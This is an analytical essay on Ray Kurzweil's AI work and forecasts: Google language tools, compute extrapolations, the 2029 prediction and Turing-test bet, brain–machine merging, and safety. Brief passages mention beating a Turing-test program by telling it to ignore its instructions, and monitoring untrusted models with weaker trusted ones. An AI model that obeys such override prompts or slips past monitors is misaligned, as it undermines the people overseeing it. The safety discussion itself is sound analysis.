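Kurzweil's later preference for hidden Markov models was reasonable, since he had built successful speech products with them. But speech recognition had already shifted toward neural networks before his book came out. A traditional recognizer used one statistical method to judge how well each slice of sound matched each possible speech sound, and a hidden Markov model to work out the most likely sequence. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft used a neural network with many layers for the matching. On a test of recorded telephone conversations, the share of words the system got wrong fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent.

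The hidden Markov model still handled the sequence, but over the following years engineers gave that job to neural networks too. Google also switched its translation service to neural networks in late 2016. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes how Jun Rekimoto, a professor in Tokyo, learned of the change late one night from a burst of social media posts about Google Translate.

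Kurzweil adapted quickly to deep learning. Two months after he started at Google, he told an interviewer that it was what he would call "hierarchical learning", which made it sound like a version of his own theory. He planned to invent a diagram-like way to represent the meaning of a sentence, collect many sentences with their correct diagrams, and have a deep learning program learn to translate one into the other. By 2018 he had given up his earlier engineering preference, telling Ford that "it actually is better to use deep learning" in a machine, though he still believed that modules in the brain do something equivalent to a Markov process.

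Kurzweil still had some reservations about deep learning. It needed huge numbers of labeled examples, a problem he summed up with the motto "Life begins at a billion examples." He thought a hierarchy of small modules could learn from far fewer, as people do, because it could apply what it had learned in one area to another. He also expected such a hierarchy to be easier to understand, since an engineer could see which module had influenced a decision.

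### What did Kurzweil's team build?

When Ford asked for a Google product that used these ideas, Kurzweil named Smart Reply, which suggests three short answers to an email. The feature did not begin with his team. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the original system, and Kurzweil is not listed as an author. That system already used deep learning and assisted with 10 percent of all mobile replies in Inbox, a Google email app.

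Kurzweil's group contributed a cheaper way to choose the replies. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), a neural network turns the incoming email $x$ into a list of numbers, or vector, $h_x$, and turns each possible reply $y$ into another vector, $h_y$. The score of a reply is the dot product of the two:

$$S(x,y)=h_x\cdot h_y$$

A dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions of two vectors and adds the results. Suppose an email proposing lunch has the vector (2, 1). If "See you there" is (2, 0) and "Happy birthday" is (0, 1), their scores are 4 and 1, so the program ranks "See you there" higher. Real vectors have hundreds of positions, and training adjusts the network so that actual pairs of emails and replies score highly.

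The reply vectors don't depend on the email, so Google could compute them in advance for a fixed list of replies, drawn from millions of common messages, and then search for the best matches. The search finds about 100 good candidates. A final step removes near-duplicates and makes sure the user gets a negative option if the other two are positive. The new method matched the quality of the earlier system with a small fraction of the computing.

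*Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), which lists Kurzweil as its last author, applied a similar idea to sentences in general. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a programmer can use them to get good results with only a few labeled examples. The team released two versions. One is a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate the words in a sentence to each other. The other, as *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) explains, averages the vectors of the words and of neighboring word pairs, then passes the average through an ordinary deep network. It is less accurate but needs less computation, because the Transformer's computation grows with the square of the sentence's length.

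The averaging version is far from Kurzweil's theory, which treats memory as a set of ordered sequences. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average of single words, so the model can distinguish them only by their word pairs. Neither version builds its own hierarchy from experience, since engineers chose the number of layers in advance, as they did for Smart Reply. Kurzweil told Ford that his systems had a further hierarchy beyond deep learning, but these models work without one.

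Talk to Books, which the team introduced in 2018, was closer to his old argument about Watson and scale. A user asked a question in ordinary language, and in half a second the program searched 600 million sentences from 100,000 books for good answers, using meaning rather than keywords. Kurzweil called his team's projects "crude simulations of the neocortex". They were useful language tools, but that description seems generous because other groups were building similar ones without any theory of the neocortex.

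### What today's language models share with the theory

Today's large language models have more in common with Kurzweil's theory than his team's early products did. Their later layers generally learn to represent more abstract things than their earlier ones. They learn by predicting the next piece of text, much as a reader in his example expects an E after APPL. They needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, as he and Page had expected. A Transformer also repeats one block dozens of times, with the same design but different learned connections, which is fairly close to Kurzweil's view of the neocortex as one repeated module.

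Language models differ considerably from Kurzweil's design in the details. His hierarchy grows by a level or two at a time, while a language model has all its layers from the start and trains them together. After each prediction, the training program works out how every connection contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. Kurzweil wanted each module to stand for one pattern, but a single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and one idea is usually spread over many units. This is why the models are hard to interpret and lack the transparency he hoped for. They also lack the downward signals in his design. Information passes up through the layers once for each new piece of text, and expectations come from attention to the earlier words.

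The largest difference between people and large language models is how much language they need to learn from. Kurzweil wanted to explain how people learn from few examples. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while the models train on trillions.

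## Why did Kurzweil predict human-level AI by 2029, and how does that date look now?

Kurzweil got the date by extrapolating the exponential fall in the price of computing, which had gone on for more than a century. He estimated how much computing a brain does, worked out when an affordable computer could match it, and added some time for developing the software. He has kept to 2029 since 1999. By late 2026, several prominent forecasters expected human-level AI in 2029 or sooner.

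### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil made an early statement of the argument in full in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which he opened by complaining that people expect the future to resemble the present. He argued that progress compounds because people use each generation of technology to build the next. Better computers help engineers design better chips, and as computing gets cheaper, companies invest more in it. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he wrote that the power and price-performance of information technologies were doubling roughly every year. For computers, price-performance means calculations per second per dollar.

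Kurzweil's chart of computing begins with the machines that tabulated punched cards for the 1890 American census. The trend then continued through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes the shrinking of components on a flat chip, so it covers only the last of these. In a piece for Edge, he wrote that engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. Transistors then replaced the tubes, and he expected three-dimensional chips to replace flat ones when those reached their limit.

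Kurzweil also thought the growth was speeding up. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he put the doubling time at three years in the early twentieth century, two years in the middle of the century and less than one year by the time he was writing.

If computing power doubles every $d$ years, the time it takes to grow from $C_0$ to $C_1$ is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{C_1}{C_0}\right)$$

This makes the forecast fairly insensitive to mistakes about the brain's computing power. If Kurzweil's estimate were 100 times too low, computers would need another 6.6 doublings, which would take less than seven years at one doubling a year. Underestimating the doubling time would be worse, because it would lengthen the whole wait.

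### How much computing does a brain need?

In the book, Kurzweil estimates that simulating one cycle of one pattern recognizer takes about 3,000 calculations. With 300 million recognizers running at 100 cycles a second, the total is about 10^14 (a hundred trillion) calculations per second. He allows 72 bytes of memory for each recognizer, mostly to store which others it connects to, or about 20 billion bytes in all. The lower neuron count that Azevedo and colleagues found would roughly halve both figures, which would shift the date by only the time computing power takes to double once.

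The roboticist Hans Moravec had also arrived at 10^14 by scaling up from a part of the visual system that engineers had already recreated. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Kurzweil's calculation assumes that his modules exist and that software can ignore most of what happens inside them. Simulating individual neurons would take far more computation.

By this estimate, powerful enough hardware already existed in 2012, but it was expensive. In the self-interview for How to Create a Mind, Kurzweil said that the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Sequoia, could do about 10^16 calculations per second, enough for a hundred brains, while a desktop computer could do about 10^10. He predicted that personal computers would "routinely" reach 10^14 well before the end of the decade.

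That forecast implied much faster growth than his own law. Going from 10^10 to 10^14 takes 13.3 doublings, so the forecast required one about every six months. At one doubling a year, desktops would have reached 10^14 in early 2026.

Kurzweil allowed for specialized chips, which helps his prediction considerably. Nvidia's GTX 680, a $500 graphics card from 2012, already performed about 3 × 10^12 calculations per second, only five doublings short of 10^14. In December 2017 Nvidia released the Titan V, a $3,000 desktop card that reached 1.1 × 10^14 with the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks. A year later, a card costing a little over $1,000 was about as fast. So a hobbyist could buy the machine he described roughly on time, but it wasn't routine, since an ordinary office laptop in 2019 managed perhaps 10^12. The GTX 680's figure is also for more precise arithmetic, and Nvidia's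 consumer cards didn't pass 10^14 at that precision until 2025.

The longer trend is also slower than he expected. The research group Epoch AI found in 2022 that the performance of graphics chips per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. AI developers still got much more computing because they spent much more. Epoch estimates that the computation used to train the leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Cheaper chips account for only a small part of that growth. Kurzweil deserves some credit for including rising investment in his explanation of the law.

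### Is it a law, and does complexity slow it down?

Colin McGinn objected that the law of accelerating returns is only a past trend, which isn't guaranteed to continue. Kurzweil had already answered a similar criticism that Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen made in MIT Technology Review in 2011. Kurzweil replied that many scientific laws describe the combined result of unpredictable events. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, predict the behavior of a gas very well even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule.

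The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Physicists can derive the behavior of a gas from the motion of its molecules, and they know roughly when the simple gas laws fail. Kurzweil has no similar way to calculate a doubling time. The recent slowdown in price-performance is the kind of change that McGinn's objection allows for.

Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves mainly argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress in understanding natural systems such as the brain. As scientists learn more about such a system, they find more special cases and need more specialized theories, a problem they argued faster computers do not solve. Kurzweil answered with his argument about the genome and the forest, that the brain's design has to be much simpler than the brain itself.

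Allen was probably right about the brake on neuroscience, which still has no agreed account of how the neocortex works. But he and Kurzweil both expected AI to depend on understanding the neocortex, and engineers have since built capable language models largely without that understanding.

Allen also called systems like Watson brittle and unable to generalize. Kurzweil replied in the self-interview that one could say something similar about people, and that Watson's specialty wasn't narrow, since it included all of Wikipedia. Allen's criticism has held up better. IBM spent years trying to adapt Watson to medicine, with disappointing results, and sold much of that business in 2022.

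Kurzweil had stronger evidence that software improves quickly. He quoted a report by President Obama's science advisers about a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000. This was a single problem in a field with unusually good algorithms, but language models later showed a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, several times faster than chip performance per dollar improved.

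### From 1999 to the bet with Mitch Kapor

In *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, Orf (2026) traces the 2029 date to 1999 and writes that Kurzweil expected human-level AI once computers could do a trillion operations per second. That figure looks like a mistake, because a supercomputer had already passed that speed by 1997. In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it around 2020.

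The estimate of 10^14 in 2012 was 200 times lower. At one doubling a year, this should have made the hardware available seven to eight years earlier, yet the date for AI stayed at 2029. Kurzweil may have thought that software would take longer. The date seems to depend on his judgment about software at least as much as on the chart.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. According to a copy of the wager, *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stakes go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that people learn mainly through experience, which a machine can't get from reading. Boris Katz made much the same objection a decade later.

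The rules, set out by Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, are demanding. Three judges each spend two hours in text conversation with each of four candidates, a computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

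If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would still fail the ranking test about 44 percent of the time. Each session has at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Kurzweil can call for a session before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money, and more attempts would improve his chances.

Nobody appears to have held an official session yet, so the bet is presumably still open. In late 2025, the 525 people answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

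### Have computers already passed?

Kurzweil has been fairly strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 the organizers of a competition announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed it. Kurzweil published his own conversation with the chatbot to show how poor it was. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real success.

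*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides much better evidence. Interrogators chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes, then decided which was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56 percent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 percent of the time, so they were not just guessing.

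Jones and Bergen had told the successful models to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With only a basic instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36 percent and LLaMa's to 38. The researchers also ran a 15-minute version, in which the newer GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games. This makes it less likely that the models succeeded only because the games were short. But the judges in Kurzweil's bet would have eight times as long with each candidate, and could use the methods that worked best for judges in the study, such as typing nonsense or telling the program to ignore its instructions.

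Passing the test would settle the bet but would not show that a machine had human-level intelligence. Interrogators asked about knowledge and reasoning in only 12 percent of games and mostly made small talk or asked about personal matters. A candidate's ignorance was often a good sign that it was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". A machine could be better at mathematics than any mathematician and fail because it knows too much, or pass while unable to do most jobs. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a recent article in *Science* that proposes no longer asking whether AI can imitate or replace people.

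Kurzweil's broader standard, that AI match people in every way they were better than machines in 2012, is therefore more important. It is also harder to check, since nobody has written rules for it.

### Is 2029 still a reasonable date?

itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) reported in September that Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045.

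Some forecasters now consider 2029 late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That standard is close to Kurzweil's but stricter in one way, because he compared AI with people in general.

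Their method resembles Kurzweil's in that they also extend trends and expect technology to speed up its own development, but they look directly at AI research instead of the price of computing. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for most of the increase. METR's plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues admit that this speed surprised them. Three months earlier, they had put its chance at less than 4 percent even in their most aggressive model, so their new forecasts could easily change again.

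Other forecasts are closer to Kurzweil's. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AI with general human abilities was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but it also mentions many skeptics.

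Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI will keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will adapt much more slowly. If AI discovers a promising drug, for instance, clinical trials still take years. This resembles Allen's brake, but applies to society rather than science. It doesn't really challenge the 2029 date, because Kurzweil was predicting what AI would be able to do, and a machine could match people long before hospitals and courts had changed how they work.

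Their other argument is more of a problem for Kurzweil. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks, and they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kurzweil's standard of "every respect" includes open-ended research and physical skills, so AI could fail a strict reading of it in 2029 even if it were far ahead of people in most office work. The date looks quite plausible for that work and more doubtful for the rest.

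### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expected people to respond to smarter machines by merging with them, using devices the size of blood cells in the 2030s. In the self-interview he bases this date on another trend, that technology shrinks about 100-fold in volume per decade. But that rate seems too slow to produce such devices in the 2030s. In 2011 researchers at the University of Michigan built a computer of about one cubic millimeter, roughly ten million times the volume of a red blood cell. At 100-fold per decade, shrinking a computer from that size to the size of a red blood cell would take 35 years, until about 2046.

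Today's brain implants are much cruder. Neuralink's device, which lets people with paralysis control a computer, has about a thousand electrodes, while the cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Kurzweil still supports the idea and advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says expanding how we think is "the definition of humans."

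The philosopher Susan Schneider replies in the same article that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be you. Kurzweil answers in the book that bodies constantly replace their own material, so a person could survive gradual replacement. This argument works well for new parts that do the same job as the old ones. It's less convincing for someone who becomes a million times more intelligent, since that changes what the person is like as well as what they are made of.

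Kurzweil's later date of 2045, for the Singularity, is also questionable. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he tied it to when each year's new computers would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions why the profound change would not come sooner, since the much smaller amounts of computing in the early 2030s should already be disruptive.

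### Would the machines be conscious?

Kurzweil says that people with computers in their brains would stay conscious, just as patients with implants for Parkinson's disease do. He also predicts that people will accept an AI as a conscious person if it gets the joke, can be funny and expresses convincing love.

That prediction is about people, and it may come true. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, told Fortune he expects many researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, insists that AI systems feel nothing and warns against believing otherwise.

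Passing the Turing test is poor evidence that a machine is conscious. In Jones and Bergen's study, a page of advice about slang and personality doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, but the advice is unlikely to have made the model conscious. Kurzweil conceded in the book that accepting such machines as conscious would take a leap of faith.

### "An even smarter AI to protect you"

Kurzweil covers the dangers of AI in a few lines of the self-interview. He compares AI with fire, which cooked food but also burned down villages. He admits that a hostile AI smarter than you would be bad news, and his solution is "an even smarter AI to protect you."

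The obvious problem is making sure the protector is safe. If people know how to build a smarter AI that reliably protects them, they could have built the first one the same way. Without that knowledge, the protector is a greater danger than the AI it guards against, and adding a third, smarter AI only repeats the problem. It is also unclear whom the protector would protect. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raises a version of this question in Fortune when he asks whose values an AI should follow if people disagree.

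Kurzweil's answer makes more sense against human criminals who use AI, because defenders with better tools can often stop them. Against AI that might act against its own users, some safety researchers would take nearly the opposite approach. They check an untrusted model's work with a weaker model that they have good reason to trust.

Kurzweil later took the problem more seriously. In a 2014 essay for TIME, *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed to the safety guidelines that biologists drew up for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and argued that the most important protection was improving human governance and social institutions. He was also reassured that AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people. But most of those people only use AI, and a handful of companies decide how to train the most powerful models.

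In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil distinguishes deliberate misuse from AI that pursues the wrong goal, either because its designers specified the goal badly or because it learned a different one in training. He discusses using weaker AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones, which is a much better answer than he gave in 2012. Researchers still don't know whether such methods will work on systems far more capable than their supervisors, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to ensure the safety of an AI that can replace their best researchers.

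They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Kurzweil rejected a six-month pause that other researchers proposed in 2023, saying that its terms were too vague and that anyone who paused would fall behind the rest. An agreement that covered every leading developer would address his concern about falling behind, if governments could enforce it.
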